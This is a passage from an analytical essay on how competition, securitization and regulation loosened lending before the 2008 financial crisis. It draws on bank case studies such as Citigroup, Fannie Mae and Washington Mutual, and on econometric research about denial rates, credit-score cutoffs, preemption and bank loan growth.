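Citigroup's consumer arm did not make the exotic mortgages that its rivals were selling. Prince said so in a speech in Los Angeles in April 2007 and again in a letter to his board on 15 August. In the speech, he called such loans "clearly not appropriate" for some of the communities where brokers sold them. In the 2010 interview, he recalled that the consumer business had "suffered the revenue loss" of staying out for several years, but he gave no figure.

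The speech and the letter carry more weight than the interview because Prince wrote them before anyone at the top of Citigroup expected large losses. They show that a big bank like Citigroup could refuse a profitable product in this business on its own, despite pressure from rivals, and survive the lost revenue.

The refusal did not cover the whole bank. In the same letter, Prince told the board that the consumer arm had bought some aggressive loans as part of larger portfolios, and that the investment bank had sold securities backed by other lenders' subprime mortgages. He told the Commission that he saw these activities as a continuum. He did not object to trading bonds already on the market, but he did not want Citigroup to pay other firms to make loans it would not make itself.

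Citigroup may have been financing exotic mortgages made by other lenders. The Commission's lawyer showed Prince a list of the bank's warehouse lines to mortgage lenders and put their total initial size at more than $11 billion. New Century had such a line from August 2006 until March 2007, a few weeks before its bankruptcy. Prince said that he had not known of it and that, as chief executive, he did not approve such lines. A lawyer for Citigroup pointed out that each agreement limited the types of loan it covered, so the list does not prove that the money went into exotic mortgages. Still, a firm can give up a risky product in one division while another division earns money from lenders that may be selling it.

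He gave conflicting accounts of whether he approved one purchase. Early in the interview he said that the investment bank had wanted to buy Ameriquest, a large, struggling subprime lender, and that he had approved the deal on condition that it make no more exotic loans. The purchase closed in September 2007. Near the end of the interview, while listing times he had held the bank back, he said that he "turned down the Ameriquest deal". Perhaps he rejected one proposal and later accepted another, but he did not say so. He also said that so much had happened since then that his memories of that autumn's conversations had "telescoped" together. The version he recalled while defending his record was more flattering, though he was not necessarily being dishonest.

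The losses that ended his career came from a business in which he had not described any pressure. Citigroup held about $40 billion of super-senior CDO tranches. Nearly all of this was made up of two amounts from the bank's 2007 presentations: $14.6 billion of tranches on its books and $24.5 billion of "liquidity puts", which were promises to fund CDO tranches if the short-term borrowing behind them became unavailable.

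Prince said that he did not know about these holdings until September 2007, and that knowing earlier would have changed nothing. He said that $40 billion of top-rated paper would not have caught his attention on a $2 trillion balance sheet. The holding was only 2% of Citigroup's assets, but losses come out of equity. At leverage of 16 to 1, the figure Moynihan gave for bank holding companies, Citigroup would have had about $125 billion of equity, and the holding would have equaled nearly a third of it.

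Citigroup's June 2007 presentation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supports Prince's claim that the bank thought these bonds safe. Citigroup left them out of its totals for subprime exposure because the rating agencies put their chance of default below 0.01%. Its staff also tested the effect of falling house prices. Prince remembered them telling him that prices would have to drop 30% nationwide before the bank had problems, which had not happened since the Depression. In July, Citigroup reported the best six months in its 200-year history.

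In September and early October, Thomas Maheras, who ran trading at the investment bank, kept telling Prince that Citigroup would "never" lose a penny on the super-seniors. The bank's finance and risk chiefs were less sure. In mid-October the rating agencies downgraded thousands of mortgage securities within days. Citigroup had been estimating its loss at $200 million or $300 million, but the finance chief then phoned Prince to say that it would be $8 billion. Prince resigned within days. He told the Commission that if he had ordered the bank to sell its AAA bonds that spring, "I would have sounded like a lunatic."

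The supervisors' minutes support Prince on this point. They record that the nature, origin and size of the CDO holdings surprised many of Citigroup's senior managers and directors. The minutes are better evidence than Prince's own word because the supervisors were criticizing the bank when they wrote them.

Citigroup expanded its mortgage securities business deliberately, even if its executives did not understand the risk. In *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* (2010), Maheras told the Commission that he had led the bank's capital markets business from 2004 and co-headed its investment bank from January 2007. He testified that Citigroup chose to take on more mortgage securities after a study by a leading consulting firm, and that senior management saw CDOs as a source of long-term growth, according to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. Richard Bowen, a senior underwriter in the bank's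 mortgage business, testified that he had warned its risk team about toxic loans as early as 2006.

Citigroup also faced competition in the CDO business. A presentation prepared for Prince in September 2007 ranked the bank first or second in the market. According to the presentation, Citigroup's CDO deals grew 50% from 2005 to 2006, while the market as a whole grew 95%. Its revenue from those deals rose only 30%, so it earned about 13% less per dollar of deals. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found similar pressure on CDO managers. One of them, Wing Chau, said that fees on the riskier type of CDO had fallen by half and that managers could keep up their income only by producing more.

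Some of these managers argued about the pressure in public before the crash. When the investment firm PIMCO stopped managing new CDOs, one of its directors told an industry conference that the firm would not harm its clients or its reputation for fees. Armand Pastine of Maxim Group, a rival manager, replied that leaving a profitable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out", and that the managers who stayed were "doing it right". Pastine spoke without hindsight, and he defended staying as sound business, not as something rivals had forced on his firm. Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments, and the rating agencies cut the other six to junk.

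Citigroup therefore illustrates two explanations. Its chief executive disliked the terms of buyout loans but went along because others did. He and most of those around him saw no danger in super-senior tranches, as in the model of neglected risk by Gennaioli and colleagues. We should be a little suspicious of these accounts because they suit him. He blamed competition for the loans, where he could not deny having known the risk, and said he was unaware of the risk in the tranches, where the losses were largest. But in each case someone with no stake in his defence gives a similar account.

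An official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave a third explanation in a 2007 internal memo. The official worried that committees close to risky products might get used to them and miss gradual changes, and wanted Citigroup to send its most extreme deals to more senior people from time to time. This kind of drift can happen without any rivals, but rivals speed it up if bankers judge what is normal by looking at one another.

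### Fannie Mae's lost customers

Fannie Mae's link to the government let it borrow cheaply, but its standards kept out most of the riskiest loans. When Wall Street began to buy those loans, lenders needed Fannie Mae less. Its share of new mortgage securities fell from 45% in 2003 to less than 24% in 2005, according to its filings.

Some of the pressure came from customers. The New York Times (2008) reported that Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, warned Fannie Mae's new chief executive, Daniel Mudd, at a meeting that Fannie Mae was becoming irrelevant and would lose more business if it did not buy Countrywide's riskier loans. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the exact words are uncertain. The threat was credible because Countrywide was Fannie Mae's biggest customer and could sell its loans elsewhere.

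In June 2005 Thomas Lund, the head of Fannie Mae's single-family mortgage business, told other executives that the company had reached a "strategic crossroads". According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, he set out "two stark choices": stay the course, which would protect the quality of its loans but lose revenue, market share and customers, or follow the market and accept more risk and less predictable earnings. Lund warned that risk in the mortgage market had risen sharply and that Fannie Mae lacked the means to assess the newer loans. He recommended staying the course while the company studied whether the change in the market would last.

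Lund's account is some of the best evidence of competitive pressure from any firm, because he described both the danger and what Fannie Mae would lose by avoiding it more than three years before the company collapsed. Fannie Mae publicly told its shareholders much the same, saying that it had passed up many of the new loans because the price did not cover the risk.

Fannie Mae did not hold to this. It bought and guaranteed large amounts of Alt-A and interest-only loans in 2006 and 2007, and in a confidential strategic plan for 2007 to 2011 it proposed to "take and manage more mortgage credit risk", including in the subprime market. Its managers had settled on this strategy at a two-day meeting in June, apparently in 2007, when New Century was already bankrupt. They listed a weakening housing market and "stiffer competition from new entrants and old customers" among their problems, and they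 noted that competitors had "suffered major failures" in riskier lending. They concluded that Fannie Mae, with its data and talent, could do it "the right way".

One passage shows how past success can make caution look like a mistake. The managers called the company "still remarkably risk-averse", citing ten-year credit losses of $3.1 billion against profits of $44.2 billion. The average bank's loss rate on home loans was five times the company's. They took these results as a sign that the company had room for more risk. But they also wrote that a quarter of the losses had come in 2006. That is about $780 million in one year, compared with an average of about $260 million in the previous nine. Part of the rise may reflect a larger business. Still, results from a decade of mostly rising house prices could provide little evidence of how riskier loans would perform when prices fell.

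The plan forecast that adjusted profit would rise from $4.5 billion in 2007 to $7.3 billion in 2011 and that the company's market value might grow from $65 billion to $120 billion. The government took the company over in September 2008.

Besides competition, the managers cited faster earnings growth for shareholders, and they presented riskier loans as a way to serve the company's public mission of making housing affordable. Managers who want their board to approve an expansion also have good reason to describe rivals as strong and the present course as leading to decline, just as bankers before an inquiry have reason to say they had no choice. But the company's market share had in fact fallen before the plan.

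### Countrywide and Washington Mutual

Countrywide both pressured its rivals and followed them. Its policy was to offer any kind of mortgage that a competitor offered. The SEC called this its "matching strategy" in a 2009 fraud complaint against Mozilo and two colleagues. Such a policy can make a lender looser than any of the rivals it copies. Suppose one rival accepts borrowers without proof of income but requires a 10% down payment, and another lends the full price of the house but checks the borrower's income. A lender that matches both concessions and lets customers combine them will lend the full price to people whose income nobody has checked, which neither rival would do.

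Mozilo saw the danger before the crash. In an April 2006 email quoted by the SEC, he called a loan that covered the whole price of a subprime borrower's house the most toxic product he had seen in his career. That September he wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind" on how its option loans, whose balance could grow over time, would perform if the economy weakened. The SEC chose these lines to support a fraud case, which Mozilo settled in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing, so they are not a fair sample of his views. But they do show that someone at the top of Countrywide had considered the bad outcome.

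A US Senate investigation led by Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, made public the documents from Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank with about $300 billion of assets. Bean (2016), who worked on the investigation, writes that it took over two years, and that investigators gathered more than 50 million pages and conducted 150 interviews. Both parties endorsed the findings, so the Levin–Coburn report, published in 2011, is harder to dismiss as a partisan case against the banks. However, its staff still had to choose a few hundred documents from millions of pages.

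In January 2005 Washington Mutual's managers presented the board with a "Higher Risk Lending Strategy" to move from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards subprime loans, option loans and second mortgages. The riskier loans were attractive because they had higher profit margins. By the bank's own figures, in 2005 it made about 1.5% of the loan amount when it sold a subprime loan, and about 0.2% when it sold a thirty-year fixed-rate loan.

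Two months later the bank's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, wrote to his chief risk officer that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market, and that the signs pointed to a bubble. The bank went ahead anyway, and regulators closed it in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history.

Killinger's message shows that he saw the danger, but not that rivals drove him into it. A margin more than seven times as high would tempt even a bank with no competitors. Competition probably mattered less directly, because ordinary mortgages earned so little partly because so many lenders offered them. In 2005, an executive could pursue growth through risky loans or accept little growth. The bank's documents don't establish whether shareholders would have let him accept little growth.

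### The pull of Anglo Irish Bank

Anglo Irish Bank lent mainly to property developers, and for years it reported growth and profits that larger banks could not match. Analysts and investors admired its results, and investors judged the other Irish banks by them. Peter Nyberg, a former Finnish finance official, investigated the collapse of the Irish banks for the government in *Misjudging Risk* (2011). He found that the other banks had loosened their lending as they tried to keep up with Anglo Irish. He called the copying between banks "herding" and the pressure to agree inside each bank "groupthink".

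The Irish case shows that a lending race can start without loan sales, though selling loans may make one worse. The American lenders sold many of their loans, so it is hard to tell how much they were driven by competitors and how much by the chance to pass bad loans on to someone else. The Irish banks mostly kept their property loans and took the losses themselves, yet they still followed the most aggressive bank among them.

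Several of the people Nyberg interviewed said they might have lost their jobs or reputations if they had consistently argued for a more cautious policy. Prince said something similar about his bankers. In both cases, people who went along with a boom are guessing what would have happened to them if they had not, and most never tried it. Even if they overestimated the danger, their fear could have been real and could have changed how they lent. To find out how much competition loosened lending, we need to compare loans made where competition was strong with loans made where it was weaker.

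## Loan data on whether competition loosened lending, and whether rules held it back

Since 1975 a federal law has required most US mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to publish data on the applications they receive. Economists can use these records to compare cities where many new lenders arrived during the boom with cities where few did. The main difficulty is that rising house prices attract new lenders to a city and also, for a while, make every loan there safer. So if existing lenders relax their standards when rivals arrive, the cause might be rising prices rather than competition.

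### What existing lenders did when new ones arrived

In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) used more than 50 million loan applications made between 2000 and 2006 in about 380 metropolitan areas. They measured lending standards mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down. Subprime lenders turned down 50% on average, compared with 18% for prime lenders, whose customers mostly had good credit.

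The three economists compared each area with itself in other years and removed changes common to the whole country. They also controlled for the growth of local house prices, incomes, unemployment, and the number of applications and lenders. When new subprime lenders took an extra 10 percentage points of an area's applications, existing subprime lenders' denial rate was about 1.5 points lower. Among prime lenders the difference was about 0.2 points, barely distinguishable from zero.

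This is a small effect. In an average year the newcomers took 8% of subprime applications, which would lower the existing lenders' denial rate from about 51% to about 50%. The denial rate fell by about 1.8 percentage points when either the newcomers' share or house price growth rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something varies), and by about 1.5 points when applications doubled.

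The arrival of new lenders in a city had almost no correlation with existing lenders' denial rates a year earlier, which suggests that the new lenders weren't picking cities where standards were already slipping. The new lenders also borrowed at slightly lower rates, 2.7% against 2.9%. The economists conclude that local lenders were "forced" to cut their standards, but they put that word in quotation marks themselves and warn readers to be careful about treating their estimates as causal.

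Looser lending can also push up house prices, so they looked for price changes that lenders could not have caused. They used an index of how close the biblical end times seem to be, because earlier research had shown that when it rises, house prices rise faster in areas with many evangelical Christians. Using only these price changes, they estimated that 10 points of extra annual price growth lowered the subprime denial rate by 5.8 points, compared with 3.1 in their main estimate. The method is too odd and imprecise to put much weight on the exact figure, but it suggests that rising prices themselves loosened lending.

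Denial rates fell as applications rose in the subprime market, where lenders knew little about borrowers, but not in the prime market, where credit histories were easy to obtain. This result supports the model by Dell'Ariccia and Marquez in which banks stop testing applicants when many of them are new to every bank.

Denial rates are a crude measure of standards, however. A lender that stops asking for proof of income will attract weaker applicants, and may still turn down as many of them as before. After the economists adjusted for other influences, subprime denial rates barely changed between 2002 and 2006, while exotic mortgages were spreading. Entry may therefore have loosened lending in ways these records don't show.

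The finding on entry also comes from a draft. In its summary, the published article, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), attributes the looser standards mainly to growing demand for loans and does not mention entry.

### The dispute over a credit score of 620

Lenders might also have become careless because they were selling their loans, regardless of what their rivals did. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found lower subprime denial rates in areas where lenders sold more of their loans within a year. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of loans sold was associated with a denial rate 1.2 percentage points lower before 2004 and 2.3 points lower from 2004 on. But lenders may have sold more loans in places where they were already lending loosely.

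Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening*, tried to get around this problem by comparing borrowers with almost identical FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, which mostly fall between 500 and 800. Someone with a score of 621 is about as likely to repay as someone with 619. But Keys and colleagues argued that investors preferred loans with scores of at least 620 as a rule of thumb. A lender that expected to sell a loan that met this cutoff would then have less reason to check things the score leaves out, such as how secure the borrower's income was.

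The data covered more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold to investors. Among loans with little or no proof of income, about twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often within two years, even though their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. With an average default rate of about 5%, that is an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Interest rates and loan sizes relative to house values were about the same on both sides of 620.

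Loans to borrowers who fully documented their income had a similar cutoff at 600. There were twice as many loans above it as below it, but default rates did not differ significantly. This fits the theory, because a lender with full documents had less to learn from its own checks.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at 620 but explain the jump differently. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of borrowers with scores above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae adopted similar cutoffs. Both companies built the cutoffs into software that most lenders came to use, even for loans they meant to keep. A lender following these instructions would check a borrower with a score of 621 less carefully than one with 619, whether or not it planned to sell the loan.

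Keys and colleagues mainly used data on loans lenders had sold, so they could not show that lenders sold a larger share of loans above the line. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. The table shows their results for loans made from 2003 to 2007. A loan counts as in default if the borrower fell more than 60 days behind within three years.

| Size of loan | Credit score | Jump in default rate (points) | Jump in share of loans sold (points) |
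|---|---|---|---|
| Within Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's limit | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Within the limit | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Above the limit | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Above the limit | 660 | +3.2 | No clear change |

Defaults jumped at both scores, but the share of loans sold hardly changed. Lenders were still using the cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after the market for privately issued mortgage bonds had shut down.

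Both sides also cited Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending in 2002 and later weakened or repealed them. Keys and colleagues argued that the laws made loans harder to sell, and found that the gap in loan numbers at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and then returned. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also banned some risky lending directly, and estimated that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

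Keys and colleagues objected that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other for loans sold to private firms. Bubb and Kaufman answered that both kinds of buyer had owned 18% of the loans within the size limit at different times. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, later included loans that banks had kept and still found that selling loans affected how subprime lenders checked borrowers who provided little documentation.

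Bubb and Kaufman have the better argument about the cutoff. Freddie Mac's instructions alone would have produced the jump in defaults, so we can't use the jump to measure how much damage selling loans did. But selling may still have weakened lenders' checks. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a statistical model of defaults to years when lenders sold relatively few subprime loans. When they applied it to later years, when lenders sold far more, it predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers with low scores or little documentation. We would expect this if lenders had stopped looking beyond the numbers, although much else in the mortgage market changed between the two periods.

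The dispute also provides evidence that a private rule can work. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large buyers of mortgages, told lenders how carefully to check borrowers, and lenders across the country complied. They had good reason to, because the two companies could stop buying from a lender that broke the rules. That deterrent weakened once lenders could sell to Wall Street, as Fannie Mae found when Countrywide threatened to take its riskier loans elsewhere.

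### Which borrowers got the extra credit

Economists also disagree about who received the new loans. Mian and Sufi (2009), in *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion*, compared ZIP codes within the same county. Between 2002 and 2005, mortgage lending grew fastest in ZIP codes with many subprime borrowers in 1996, even though incomes there were falling relative to neighbouring areas. Credit normally grows faster where incomes do, and this was the only period in the 18 years they studied when the two moved in opposite directions. Since these borrowers had not become better able to repay, the pattern suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend.

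Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016), in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, looked at individual borrowers and found that lending had grown at all levels of income and credit score. Borrowers whose incomes rose more still took out larger loans. In the crash, middle-income borrowers, high-income borrowers and those with good credit all accounted for a larger share of missed payments than before. In their view, buyers and lenders had both expected house prices to keep rising.

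Both findings can be true, because the people who buy homes in a poor neighbourhood may earn more than its other residents. Mian and Sufi also argue that the incomes on mortgage applications are unreliable because so many were inflated. The deceptive loan files that Bitner described partly support this objection. But exaggerated incomes can't explain why borrowers with good credit scores made up a larger share of the missed payments. The boom went well beyond subprime borrowers, so a theory of why subprime lenders became careless can explain only part of it.

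Neither paper tests whether lenders reacted to one another. To test that, we need a case in which something changed for one group of lenders while the rules for their competitors stayed the same.

### The banks that escaped state law in 2004

By early 2004, Georgia and more than 30 other states had passed laws against predatory mortgage lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) then ruled that such laws did not apply to the national banks it supervised, which is known as preemption. The ruling did not change the rules for other lenders.

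Di Maggio and Kermani (2017), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, used the ruling to measure what happens when some lenders become free to lend more. National banks' share of the mortgage market varied by county, and only some states had laws that the ruling could free those banks from. National optimism about housing alone should not have made lending grow faster in the counties where the ruling mattered most.

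Di Maggio and Kermani estimate that the ruling raised annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006. They link the extra credit to a 3.3% rise in the annual growth rate of house prices and a 2.2% rise in employment in businesses that serve local customers. Sharp declines followed all of these gains. An earlier draft, *Credit Induced Boom and Bust*, compared the tenth of counties where national banks were strongest with the tenth where they were weakest. It estimated an 18% increase in lending and linked it to a 19% rise in house prices. The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

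The extra credit also reduced missed payments during the boom and increased them in the bust. A borrower in trouble can usually sell the house or refinance while prices are rising, so looser lending helped make its own risk harder to see. A bank that judged the new loans by their first two years would have seen better results than before and might reasonably have made more of them.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2016) found in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* that, after the ruling, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws made many more loans with prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a mortgage early. Competing lenders outside the OCC's supervision also took more risk in counties where OCC-supervised lenders had a large market share. They made more interest-only loans, adjustable-rate loans and loans that put off repayment of the amount borrowed.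 The state laws did not restrict these features.

This is the most direct evidence that rivals' behaviour loosened lending, because the rules had not changed for the lenders that responded. It also shows a weakness in the state laws, which could stop a lender from copying a national bank's prepayment penalties but not from competing by taking a risk the laws did not cover.

The response may not have been pure rivalry, though. The ruling also seems to have raised house prices in the counties where national banks were strong, which would have made risky loans look safer to every lender there. Some competitors may have loosened their terms to keep customers, and others because the local housing market looked healthy. The national banks' lending was the original cause either way. The difference matters mainly to a lender that wants to hold back. It can accept losing customers, but it can't avoid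 valuing its collateral using local house prices, which its rivals have helped to inflate.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Di Maggio and Kermani found that complex mortgages increased significantly more at banks that had performed poorly in the previous quarters, and they described a "race to the bottom" among distressed institutions. This partly supports the risk-shifting model, in which owners with little equity left to lose take the most risk, though a bank can have a few bad quarters and still have plenty of equity.

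The state laws may have prevented some harm where they still applied. *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, a summary by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, reports that the foreclosure rate in June 2008 was 12% higher in states without such laws. This is weak evidence, because states that pass strict lending laws probably differ from other states in many ways.

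Given these studies, rising house prices are unlikely to be the only reason lending loosened. Higher prices loosened lending, but looser lending also raised prices, and some lenders took more risk when only their competitors' rules had changed. In the terms used for defection, the loosening was self-reinforcing while prices rose. These studies can't be used to estimate how much of the national boom came from competition, because they measure differences between places. If low interest rates or a shared faith in housing loosened lending equally everywhere, comparing counties would not reveal it.

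### The limit on buyout loans and the lenders it did not cover

In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on leveraged lending that was close to what Charles Prince says he asked for in 2007. Among other things, it warned banks about deals that would leave a company with debts of more than six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and similar charges. The guidance applied to banks but not to the investment funds and other firms that make the same kind of loan.

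Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, mostly at large banks under close supervision. The guidance was vague at first, and for more than a year it had little effect even on the banks it covered. Lending fell only after regulators clarified the guidance in November 2014 with a list of answers to common questions.

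Much of the business then moved to nonbanks. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank Report Examines the Effects of US Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a digest of the research, reports that the volume of nonbank leveraged lending nearly doubled after the guidance. The nonbanks made more loans but not larger ones, which suggests they could not fully replace the banks.

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had looser lending policies than banks. The nonbanks took customers from the restrained banks without offering worse loans, and there is no sign that restraining the banks made the average loan riskier. After the 2004 ruling, by contrast, lenders took on riskier terms because their competitors had been freed from restrictions.

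However, the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. In that case, the nonbanks' investors would take the first losses, and the banks would lose money only once the investors' money was gone. Suppose a bank lends $100 million directly to indebted companies and the loans lose a fifth of their value. The bank loses $20 million. If a fund had instead made the loans with $40 million from its investors and $60 million borrowed from the bank, the investors would have absorbed the whole $20 million. If the loans had lost half their value, the investors would have lost their $40 million and the bank would have lost the remaining $10 million.

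In this example the bank is safer than before, but its remaining exposure is a tail risk, much like a super-senior tranche. Its safety depends on how much of their own money investors have put into the fund and whether the fund values its loans honestly. Kim and colleagues concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' leveraged lending, but they were less sure that it had achieved its broader purpose.

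The OCC (2025) and the FDIC rescinded the guidance on 5 December 2025. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that they called it "overly restrictive" and argued that it had helped move business to nonbanks outside regulatory oversight. They replaced it with general principles for managing risk. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* reports that they left open the possibility of a revised version.

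Banks under the OCC and the FDIC entered 2026 without the specific limits. The position of banks under the Federal Reserve was less clear, because the Federal Reserve did not withdraw its version of the guidance at the same time. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) calls it an open question whether that version has any legal force. The Government Accountability Office had decided that the guidance counted as a rule, but the regulators had never formally submitted it to Congress.

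Lending by investment funds, known as private credit, is now a concern in its own right. A Boston Fed report found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade, but that outsiders could see little of the market (Volkova, 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). Regulators have also proposed lower capital requirements for certain securitizations and corporate loans. Experts quoted in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026) say this could make financing private credit more attractive to banks.

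Officials do not yet know how much of the risk has returned to the banks. On 1 October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Four days later, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* that the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued their private-credit loans, and asking about their total exposure and the quality of their collateral.

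## Bank-by-bank statistics on who grew before 2007 and who lost afterwards

If lax lending pays at first and costs more later, an aggressive bank should look better than its rivals for a while and worse afterwards. Economists have tested this by sorting banks by how fast they grew and then tracking their profits and share prices.

In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) studied listed US banks from 1973 to 2014. Each year they ranked the banks by loan growth over the previous three years, divided them into four equal groups, and tracked each group for the next three years. The detailed figures below come from the September 2016 version and a March 2016 draft.

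The sample contains 664 banks, each with assets of more than $2 billion in 2013 dollars. It leaves out investment banks and specialist mortgage lenders, and Countrywide qualifies only from December 2007. The study examines loans that banks kept, so selling loans to investors cannot explain the results. It therefore shows what usually follows fast lending at an ordinary bank, in calm years as well as in crises, but provides little direct evidence about firms like New Century.

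### The size and length of the early advantage

The table compares the fastest-growing quarter of banks with the slowest-growing quarter. Year 0 is the last year of the growth period. Return on assets is a year's profit as a share of the bank's assets, and provisions are the money a bank sets aside during the year for bad loans. Differences are in percentage points.

| Year | Return on assets, fastest minus slowest | Provisions as a share of loans, fastest minus slowest |
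|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.21 | −0.38 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| 3 | −0.16 | +0.17 |

The average bank earned 0.77% on its assets, so the fast growers' advantage in year 0 was worth more than a quarter of a normal year's profit. At leverage of 13 to 1, typical of listed banks in 2006, it would add nearly 3 percentage points to return on equity. The advantage halved within a year, when it was only borderline significant, and was gone by the second year. By the third year, the fast growers earned clearly less than the slow ones.

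Because the table starts at the end of the growth period, the fast growers may already have been ahead for a year or two. If so, a bank might have had three or four good years before its profits fell behind, which is long enough for a manager to build a reputation.

However, the comparison with the slowest group probably makes fast growth look more profitable than it was. In year 0, the second-fastest group earned 0.29 points more than the slowest and the second-slowest group earned 0.24 points more, so both did slightly better than the fastest group. The slowest group also had by far the highest provisions in year 0, which suggests that many of its banks were still covering losses from earlier bad loans. The fastest group trailed the second-fastest by about 0.07 points in year 0 and 0.12 points in year 3. These gaps nearly vanish when the economists compare each bank with itself at other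 times, so they are only weak evidence that very fast growth was less profitable. But there is little sign that it was ever more profitable, per dollar of assets, than moderate growth.

A bank that grew fast could still earn more total profit than one that didn't, even with a lower return on assets. Suppose one bank grows 20% a year for three years while another doesn't grow. The first bank's return on assets then drops to 0.61%, while the second earns 0.77%. The first bank is 73% larger, so its total profit is more than a third higher. Its shareholders may be worse off, since they had to leave more money in the bank to support the extra loans. But a manager who cares about size or market share is better off.

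### What shareholders earned

Over the three years after the growth period, shares in the fastest-growing banks returned 7.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest-growing ones. The difference fell to between 4 and 5.5 points a year after Fahlenbrach and colleagues allowed for other traits that predict share returns, such as a firm's size and recent performance.

For most shareholders, fast growth meant mediocre returns rather than heavy losses. A portfolio of the fastest-growing banks still gained 0.93% a month on average, compared with 1.50% for the slowest-growing. But the fastest-growing banks were almost 6 percentage points more likely than the slowest to have a three-year result in the worst 5%, in which shareholders lost more than 30% a year. There was no clear difference over a single year, so an investor who checked after twelve months would have had little warning.

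Fahlenbrach and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the fast growers' poor returns. The fast growers still lagged by 4.8 percentage points a year when recession years were excluded, so bad luck with the economy doesn't explain the gap. Regional slumps don't explain it either, because the gap was 5.6 points when the economists ranked banks only against others in the same part of the country. Bad takeovers weren't the main cause, since banks that grew by making their own loans did worse than those that grew by buying other banks. Growth in assets other than loans had no effect on later returns.

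The pattern did not hold for banks with less than $2 billion in assets, or for a short time around the late 1990s and early 2000s, when fast growers' shares did better than slow growers'. So when the subprime boom began, the most recent evidence available to bankers and investors suggested that fast growth did not hurt a bank's shares.

### Whether banks and investors saw the risk

If investors had understood that fast-growing banks were making riskier loans, those banks' share prices would have been lower from the start and their later returns would have been normal. The poor returns suggest investors were surprised.

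Stock analysts' forecasts support this. At the end of the growth period, analysts expected long-term earnings growth to be 1.9 percentage points a year higher at the fastest-growing banks than at the slowest-growing ones. Three years later, after the fast growers' shares had done badly, analysts still expected a gap of 1.2 points. They also overestimated the fast growers' profits relative to the slow growers', by 1.6% of current earnings for the next year and 6% for the third year.

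The banks themselves set aside less money for losses while they were growing. In year 0, the fastest growers' provisions were lower than the slowest growers' by more than half the average bank's provision. Fahlenbrach and colleagues take this as a sign that bankers did not know their loans were riskier, which would fit the theory of neglected risk. They add that the pattern lasted for more than forty years, while bankers' pay contracts changed greatly. They argue that if managers had knowingly deceived shareholders for that long, auditors, boards or regulators should have noticed. Loan officers who had taken part in the deception would also have remembered it after becoming executives.

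This is decent evidence about analysts and investors, but weaker evidence about bankers. New loans rarely default in their first months, so fast growth lowers the ratio of provisions to loans for a while, whatever bankers believe about the risk. US accounting rules at the time also discouraged banks from recording losses before there were signs of them. A manager who wanted to hide the risk would also keep provisions low, as in Rajan's model of concealed losses. We can't tell from the accounts whether a bank that set aside too little was mistaken or dishonest.

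### The banks that did badly in both 1998 and 2008

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors fled risky assets, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost 44% of its capital in a month. A group of banks rescued the fund in September at the urging of the New York Fed. In *This Time Is the Same* (2011), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz asked whether the banks that suffered most in that crisis had learned from it by 2007.

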